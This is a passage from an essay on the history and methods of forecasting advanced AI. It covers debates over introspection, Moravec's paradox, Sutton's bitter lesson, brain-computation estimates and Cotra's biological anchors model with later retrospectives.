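Experiments also support the distinction. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, explain that people who think aloud only voice thoughts they are having anyway, whereas people who introspect for an experimenter must also observe, reflect on and order their thoughts. If so, only introspection should change how people perform. Reviews they cite found that people who think aloud solve problems about as well as people who work silently, while people who have to explain their thinking usually do better.

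But Newell and Simon's conclusions went beyond the transcript. GPS took steps that the student never mentioned, and they assumed he had taken many steps without mentioning or even noticing them. Dreyfus objected that nobody had shown these silent steps to be of the same sort as the spoken ones. He also pointed out that transcripts come from the most favourable cases, such as games and simple puzzles, where people can put some of their thinking into words. They can say much less about how they recognise a face or understand a sentence. A theory of thinking based on transcripts can therefore miss the same things that introspection misses, even if nobody introspected to produce it.

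### Dreyfus's argument from chess

Dreyfus thought that people play chess in a way no digital computer could copy. His argument starts from the number of ways a game can continue. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and 729 million ways to play the next six. A program can't examine them all, so it has to ignore most of them without missing the good ones. Simon was confident that chess masters did this with heuristics, and that researchers could discover these heuristics from transcripts and then program them.

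Dreyfus examined a transcript of a chess player that Simon had quoted. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then works through moves and replies. Dreyfus called this second activity "counting out", and asked how the player had found the rook in the first place. According to Newell, Shaw and Simon, a player considers far fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had checked every piece and its possible defenders one by one. He concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on the rook by a different process, in which cues from all over the board stay on the fringe of consciousness but make some areas look promising or dangerous. His simplest example of the fringe was a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops.

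He also considered the possibility that the player had counted out unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move occurs to the player. If it is inadequate, the player gains nothing by switching to a conscious version of it. This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a quick, rough process could pick out a few candidate moves for a slow, careful one to check, and a programmer can write both.

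Dreyfus claimed that he did not need introspection, because the transcript itself showed that the player had zeroed in. The transcript does show that something came before the counting, but Dreyfus relied on experiences such as the clock to describe what it was. He even asked what kind of program could produce the awareness of interesting areas "which is the way zeroing-in presents itself in our experience".

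The argument supports a conclusion about machines only if a machine must play chess as people do. Dreyfus assumed this when he wrote that game-playing programs fail wherever global awareness is necessary to avoid exponential growth. He expected that significant progress on such tasks would require a completely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

### Papert's reply

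Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, complained in an angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that people kept trying to settle questions about machines by introspection. Dreyfus had asked in an article how a determinate process could give rise to "experienced indeterminacy". Papert replied that one could just as well reject neurology by asking how small neural activity gives rise to an experience of largeness or blueness. He added that the question was irrelevant to an engineer, because how a player experiences a game implies nothing about whether a machine can play it.

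Papert denied that our impression of how our minds work tells us how a machine must work to get the same result. It doesn't tell us much about our own brains either. When we look at a clear blue sky, we see no trace of the separate receptors in the retina. Papert thought introspection was most persuasive when nobody mentioned it. For example, anyone who hears about a chess program remembers what playing chess is like, and the program then seems implausible by comparison.

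Papert's other main objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Papert also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Machines eventually surpassed people at chess, largely by counting out moves on a scale that Dreyfus had not considered.

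Papert aimed these objections at Dreyfus, a critic of the field, but they also apply to its optimists. Newell and colleagues wrote that they had been guided by a "firm belief" that a workable program would have to use many of the processes that people use. Dreyfus made the same assumption. The optimists thought they understood those processes and could program them, while Dreyfus thought nobody could. Neither side had shown that a machine needed them.

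Each side also had evidence that did not depend on introspection. The optimists had working programs, and Dreyfus had examples of disappointing results, including a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. This evidence is a better basis for a forecast than either side's view of how people think, although Papert was right that Dreyfus's examples were already out of date.

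### Experiments on self-report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides experimental evidence, which Papert did not, about how well people know their own minds. It reviews dozens of studies and adds several new ones. In most of the new experiments, Nisbett and Wilson changed one feature of a situation for some people and not others, measured whether the change affected what people did, and then asked them whether it had.

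| Experiment | What the feature did | What people said about it |
|---|---|---|
| 81 students memorised word pairs and later named examples of things such as detergents | Pairs such as "ocean-moon" doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs; about a third accepted an influence when asked |
| 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings | They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left | Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered |
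| Students watched a teacher act warmly or coldly | His manner changed their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent | Those who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him |
| 152 students read part of a novel, with or without a description of a messy crib | No detectable change in emotional impact | 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact |
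| Students watched a film, some of them with a power saw running outside | No detectable change in their ratings | 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one rating |

Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people who explain their own behaviour are usually judging which causes would be plausible, not observing the actual ones. In the experiment with the novel, students who had never seen the description of the crib predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students claimed to have felt, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

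We can use the likelihood rule to estimate how little such a report is worth. Of the students who heard the saw, 55% blamed it for a lower rating although it had no detectable effect. Even if everybody whose rating really did fall would also blame the saw, the fraction is at most 100/55, or about 1.8. For the crib, it is at most 100/86, or about 1.2, which would move someone from even odds to only 54% confidence. (This treats the lack of an average effect as a lack of effect on each student, which is probably not quite true.)

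There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review selective and argued that their data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues that suggest to participants what an experimenter wants to hear. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people might report more accurately if interrupted mid-thought.

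### When verbal reports are reliable

Simon returned to the question with the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they proposed that people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. People can say a thought directly if it is already in words, and translating an image into words takes a little time but does not change the thought. If the investigator asks for reasons, or for something they had not noticed, they have to work out an answer. Reports should therefore be most accurate when people talk during the task or immediately after it and do not have to explain themselves.

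Ericsson and Simon found strong evidence that reports of this kind can be accurate. In one experiment, people stated the rule they were following before sorting each card, and their choice matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

They argued that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had required information that was never in anyone's memory. For example, a shopper cannot remember whether she would have chosen differently if someone had rearranged the stockings. Many of the questions also came after the relevant thoughts had faded.

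The two sides disagreed about an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier (1931). He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. He wanted them to think of attaching a weight to one cord and swinging it. When people got stuck, he brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it moving. According to Jäkel and Schreiber, 23 of the 61 participants solved the problem shortly afterwards, but only 7 of the 23 mentioned the hint.

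Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even those few had noticed their own thinking. Some participants had seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. Ericsson and Simon emphasised that everyone who described the solution as having more than one step mentioned the hint. The people who left it out said the answer had come to them all at once. Maier questioned people only afterwards, so we don't know what they would have said if they had been thinking aloud.

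Simon had an interest in defending transcripts, since much of his work depended on them. But he and Ericsson disagreed with Nisbett and Wilson less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, and Ericsson and Simon accepted that people often do not know why they did something. A transcript can therefore be good evidence of the steps that pass through a person's attention. A forecaster who introspects, however, wants to know how thinking works, which is much closer to the questions people answered badly.

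### Moravec's paradox

Ericsson and Simon also listed what people leave out of reports of their own thinking: the intermediate stages of recognising something, the detailed steps of perceiving and moving, and anything they have practised until it is automatic. These omissions can mislead a forecaster about which tasks will be hard for machines.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. A task feels hard when it demands a lot of attention, and most of the computation behind seeing and moving happens outside our attention. Moravec's observation is therefore a paradox only if we expect the tasks that feel hard to be the ones that need the most computation. For example, multiplying 17 by 24 takes more concentration than recognising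 a friend across the street, yet a pocket calculator can do the multiplication, while computers were unable to recognise people in this way for decades.

Some early forecasts seem to have made this mistake. Dreyfus quotes a 1957 claim that a device would read a whole printed page at one glance within about two years. In 1959, the best estimates known to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel put a reliable and versatile print reader five years away. By 1963, the language researcher Anthony Oettinger expected machines in the foreseeable future to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typewriting.

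But Moravec's paradox explains only part of the early optimism, because forecasters were also too optimistic about tasks that feel hard. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963. Some researchers had also recognised the importance of perception long before Moravec. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who suspected that successes in mechanical problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could perceive patterns.

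Recent results in mathematics fit the paradox well. In July 2025, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In the example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at competition mathematics than at visual puzzles. However, such puzzles test reasoning as well as sight, and the model's successor had mostly caught up on them.

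The evidence from robotics is more mixed. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Tidying a kitchen does not feel harder than olympiad mathematics, so this also fits the pattern of machines struggling with tasks that feel easy to people. But by then Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and driving requires constant seeing and moving.

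One objection to the paradox is that people have chosen examples that fit it. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, and others are hard for both, such as predicting the weather on a particular day next month, but nobody cites these as evidence. To test the paradox fairly, researchers would need to choose tasks without regard to how well machines perform them, then check whether how difficult the tasks feel to people predicts how well machines do.

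Machines can also manage a task that people find effortless before one that people find hard. By about 2015, programs that had learned from examples could classify photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, ten years before the olympiad result.

Robots may also lag because they lack training data. Companies can train language models on enormous amounts of text, but they have no comparable record of hands folding laundry. If data is the obstacle, household robots could improve quickly once somebody collects enough of it. If the obstacle is the hidden computation that seeing and moving require, progress will depend more on faster hardware and better algorithms. Forecasters can't tell from the paradox which is true. It gives them good reason not to rank tasks by how hard they feel, but no reliable ranking to use instead.

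### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of machine learning by trial and error, thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on introspection when they design systems. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that they tend to build in their own understanding of a task, or "how we think we think". This helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but as computation gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake the hand-built system. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

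The first programs provide some evidence for this view. Newell and colleagues reported that their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic logic textbook. They attributed its success to heuristics like those people use, and estimated that exhaustive search, the main alternative they had devised, would take hundreds or even thousands of years on theorems that their program proved in minutes. But Dreyfus reports that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. He also describes a checkers program that beat a former Connecticut champion, though its creator, Arthur Samuel, had made no attempt to imitate human thinking.

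Wang's result refutes the belief that a workable program must use many human processes, at least for this kind of logic. It does not support the other half of Sutton's argument, because Wang won mainly with a better procedure rather than vastly more computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, which people now just apply to a different part of the work. For example, the networks that transformed computer vision can recognise an object wherever it appears in an image because their designers built that principle into the networks' structure, rather than having them learn it from data. Brooks also objected that ever more computation requires ever more money and energy.

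Sutton could answer that this principle is a broad fact about images, not a theory of how people see. That answer seems right, but it narrows his claim, because it allows designers to build in general facts about the world and rules out only detailed models of their own thinking. His examples are also all successes, so to know how reliable the lesson is, we would need to count the general methods that received more computation and still failed.

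Language models learn from text that people wrote, including worked solutions, arguments and explanations. They can pick up human ways of reasoning from this text without researchers having to describe that reasoning correctly or program it in.

If Sutton is even roughly right, a forecaster does not need to know how close researchers are to understanding thought. How much computation researchers will be able to afford and how efficiently their methods will use it matter more. Sutton's argument gives no estimate of how much computation would be enough.

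## The brain and evolution as measures of what is needed

Moravec tried to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need by measuring the brain. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He thought that our intuitive abilities, most of them unconscious, need trillions of operations per second. Researchers can count and weigh nervous tissue even if people are unaware of what it does.

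### From the retina to the whole brain

The calculation in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) starts with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so:

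1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied this ratio by his estimate for the retina, 10⁹ instructions per second, and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

The first half of this calculation is strong because it compares two things that do the same job. The second half assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and nobody knew whether that was true. Brain size also has the same problem as Good's neuron count, since whales have bigger brains than people.

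Moravec also tried to check his estimate for the brain against chess. He rated Deep Blue as equivalent to a general computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as strange as chess. The check is weak, because a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the estimate for the brain had been ten times larger.

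*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. This was about right, as a powerful graphics card for a home computer can now perform roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec's bolder 1988 book had estimated the brain's speed at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed early, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec was good at forecasting hardware, but he had no comparable way to forecast when people would know what software to run on it.

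### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate of the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He used four methods and consulted more than 30 experts.

The first adds up the computation needed to imitate what neurons do. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once per second, and imitating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the extremes are:

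10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second
10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The second method, Moravec's, takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. The third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations per second. The fourth method infers how much the brain computes from how much information it moves around.

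In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹. The methods he used estimate how much computation would be enough if a machine worked roughly as the brain does, and a better design might need much less.

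Carlsmith's figure is for running a finished mind. A forecaster also needs to know how much computation it takes to produce one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, or anchors, to get a range of answers.

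| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs while a person grows up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough examples to train a brain-sized network, each lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
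| Genome | Long examples, but a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

Cotra's weights for the anchors add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. A network has parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets, and a larger network needs more examples to set them well. The requirement is therefore:

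training computation = FLOP per second of the network × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose that the network runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and needs 10¹³ examples. These are round numbers close to Cotra's. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts an hour it takes about 4 × 10³², and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁶. The answer depends enormously on how long the machine has to act before it can tell whether it did well. Cotra called this the horizon length. (It is different from the time horizon, which measures how long a task a finished system can complete.)

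### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned these requirements into a forecast in four steps:

1. For each future year, she estimated how much money a project would be willing to spend on training and how much computation a dollar would buy. Multiplying the two gives the computation a project could afford.
2. She reduced every requirement as algorithms improved, on the assumption that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years.
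3. She then estimated, for each anchor, the probability that the reduced requirement would be affordable by that year.
4. She multiplied each probability by the anchor's weight and added up the results.

Suppose that in some year the probabilities are 100% for the lifetime anchor, 80%, 30% and 5% for the three neural-network anchors, 40% for the genome and zero for evolution. The total is then 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0075 + 0.04, or about 35%. (Only the weights in this example are Cotra's.)

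The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explanation by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

The economist David Roodman had reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a post about his review, quotes his main criticism of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Adding up weighted anchors makes sense if they are rival hypotheses and one of them is correct. If they are all rough measurements of the same quantity, they should instead be combined so that the most precise ones have the most influence, but nobody had a way to show which description fits.

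### A lifetime's worth of computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to test. A person who is about 32 years old has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra was writing, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* That is about a tenth of a lifetime. Published estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (20 lifetimes) for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ (500 lifetimes) for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Outsiders estimated these figures from what is known about the companies' hardware, so they could be off by a factor of two or more. Later models may have used more.

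Even if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of the range from counting synapses, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP. By these estimates, companies passed that in 2025. GPT-4 was well short of matching people across most cognitive tasks, so a lifetime's computation was not enough to match them with the methods of 2023, unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thought likely.

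One explanation is that a baby's brain starts with a structure that natural selection produced over hundreds of millions of years, whereas engineers usually start training a network from random numbers. On this view, a fair comparison has to include at least some of what evolution did.

### The argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers and Moravec also both made a more general argument for AI from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. Engineers have both, so they should be able to produce it too, probably before long. Moravec compared this with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible before people managed it.

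Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on computers. In the other, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not too hard, and engineers solve it in their own way.

They estimated what the first version would cost. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. A simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life:

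10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second

They gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The low end looks like a mistake, because their simplest model needs only a thousand times less computation, which gives 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Cotra's evolution anchor is a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP rather than a speed, although Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10⁴⁵.

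Engineers could avoid repeating much of what evolution did. They do not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they could select for intelligence alone, whereas much of natural selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and saw no good way to tell which. Estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution are therefore almost useless for predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

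The second version doesn't require an estimate of the resources needed, but it adds two premises: that producing human intelligence was manageable for evolution, and that engineers can solve a problem that was manageable for evolution. The latter premise requires evidence about engineers.

### Why evolution's success proves less than it seems to

Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Our finding that intelligence evolved here therefore seems equally probable on both hypotheses, so the fraction in the likelihood rule is 1 and we learn nothing about which is true.

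Whether that is right depends on an unsettled philosophical question. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of the people created. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. You would be one of them either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads.

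The self-indication assumption almost completely removes the objection when applied to evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were hard, so we should be practically certain that it was easy. But almost no biological evidence could overturn this conclusion. The assumption also implies that we should be certain the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that any chance beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable.

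Under the self-sampling assumption we have to look at the biology, where "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" finds two useful kinds of evidence. The first is convergent evolution, in which separate lines of descent arrive at similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so clever octopuses are evidence that the early part of the route, from simple nervous systems to fairly capable brains, was not a fluke.

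This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons may still have been a fluke. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never develop into anything like ours, just as a chess program cannot develop into a general intelligence. And no other species has reached the human level, although we may have prevented that by dominating the planet first.

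The second kind of evidence is timing. Suppose that intelligence required several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. On planets where all *n* steps nevertheless succeed, the chance that they were finished by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years and may have had 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is:

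(4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.2

If human evolution required 20 hard steps, the chance of finishing with as much time to spare as we did is about 1%, and with 100 steps it is less than one in a billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The timing also supports a less encouraging argument by the physicist Brandon Carter, who concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available on a planet. If it usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the Sun's lifetime.

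Shulman and Bostrom judged that a weakened form of the evolutionary argument still holds. It moderately supports the view that engineers who can build something like a simple nervous system would not find it absurdly difficult to go on to build human-level AI. It gives no estimate of how long that would take.

### Whether brains and computers are comparable

Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about such forecasts since the 1990s, thought that even careful biological estimates could not give a date for advanced AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his case as a dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and an invented critic.

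Yudkowsky's best-known example is about energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expected brains and AI to use computation just as differently, and thought that comparing the amounts they use seems sensible only because we know so little about how either of them uses it.

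The example proves less than he claimed. Neural networks have become more capable in a fairly regular way when given more computation along with more data, while using more electricity for the same computation does not improve them. Computation is therefore more useful to measure than energy. But this pattern comes from comparing smaller networks with larger ones, so it does not show where a brain belongs on the scale.

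Yudkowsky also argued that when advanced AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first of these. Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times per second, so the brain has to do huge numbers of things at once that a fast chip could do one after another with less computation.

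If knowledge grows, estimates of the computing power needed will tend to be too high when they are based on the most efficient method known today. Yudkowsky thought this error was predictable, and that it was wrong to treat such an estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. He noted that the 2020 report allowed for better algorithms, but he did not believe the rate of improvement it used. He calculated that this rate implied programmers with only the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program that ran on 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo.

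He also mocked Cotra's median date for being exactly thirty years away. According to a half-serious law credited to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, conceded much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI in the way the model describes, and that the model treats computation as the only obstacle when collecting data and designing the training might be harder. He still thought the model was useful for setting rough limits. By 2060, he wrote, companies would be "swimming in compute", with enough to train networks ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks, and researchers would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles, so he would be mildly surprised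 if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

He gave it at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He could see why someone might choose 25% or 75% for 2060, but not why they would go outside that range.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quoted passages in which Cotra had made the same point. If brute-force training becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have built advanced AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper method. The possibility of a better method is therefore a reason to expect AI sooner, and it does not invalidate the upper limit on the date. Cotra expected her model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when other obstacles would matter most, and too low for the distant future. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, which he thought was impressive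 at a time when most people expected nothing of the kind.

The limit holds only if brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Progress since then has mostly supported Karnofsky's view, but it is not a clean test because companies have also changed how they train these models.

However, a limit of this kind gives a reason to expect AI by a certain date but no reason to rule out an earlier one. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no positive argument to change their minds. Yet he had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. This was partly because training might require long examples, and partly because he wanted strong evidence before accepting so dramatic a claim and thought the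 evidence from biology was not strong enough.

### What went wrong with the dates

Cotra soon changed her own forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled her original estimates as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and moved the median to 2040.

Davidson's 2023 version of the model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with what had happened, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Astral Codex Ten reports his results and applies most of them to Cotra's model too.

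Every important error was in the same direction. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper. They ignored the fact that companies would also train their models for longer. Their largest error was about algorithms. They expected improvements to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as useful every year, and the measured figure was about 3.0. Altogether, they expected effective computation, the amount available adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. (The retrospective also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computation alone. If both figures are right, the forecast for computation alone was about 2.8.)

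Small differences in a growth rate matter a great deal over a long distance. Suppose that human-level AI required 12 orders of magnitude more effective computation than was available in 2020:

| Growth in effective computation per year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times (the forecast) | About 22 | 2042 |
| 8.4 times (only the algorithm figure corrected) | About 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times (as measured) | About 12 | 2032 |

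Cotra's median was later than the first row suggests because she expected spending growth to slow. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured figures.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of programs that classify photographs. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broader and less well-defined task. Later research instead found faster gains on harder tasks, where more improvements remained to be found. Even without her adjustment, the rate would have been much too low.

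Some critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs. He gave algorithms as an example, but mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also criticised her for using single values for such uncertain rates, which made the model too confident. It had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Yudkowsky was right that the estimate was too late, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the new kind of AI he expected to replace deep learning has not appeared.

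The retrospectives test the growth rates much better than the anchors. Crox's corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but that doesn't show it is right. Alexander also reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He could not tell whether this was good judgement or luck.

He tried to test the anchors against current models, which can complete tasks that take people hours, and concluded that examples lasting seconds are no longer a plausible requirement. This seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word, which is about as short as an example can be. If models trained this way can complete tasks that take people hours, short examples were more useful than Cotra's weights implied, and the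 requirement may be lower than she thought.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that Alexander gives Cotra's report too much credit. It argues that estimating how much computation AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised the model, improved it mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation required. The rest of the model can use any such estimate, including one not based on brains or evolution.

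## The record of machines that surpass people at single tasks

Forecasters can also learn from machines that already exist. Since the 1950s programmers have built machines for single tasks and compared them with people, and at several tasks the machines have gone from worse than a beginner to better than anybody. This record tests three assumptions that people often make when they reason from human intelligence:

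- A task that needs general intelligence in people also needs it in machines.
- Tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines.
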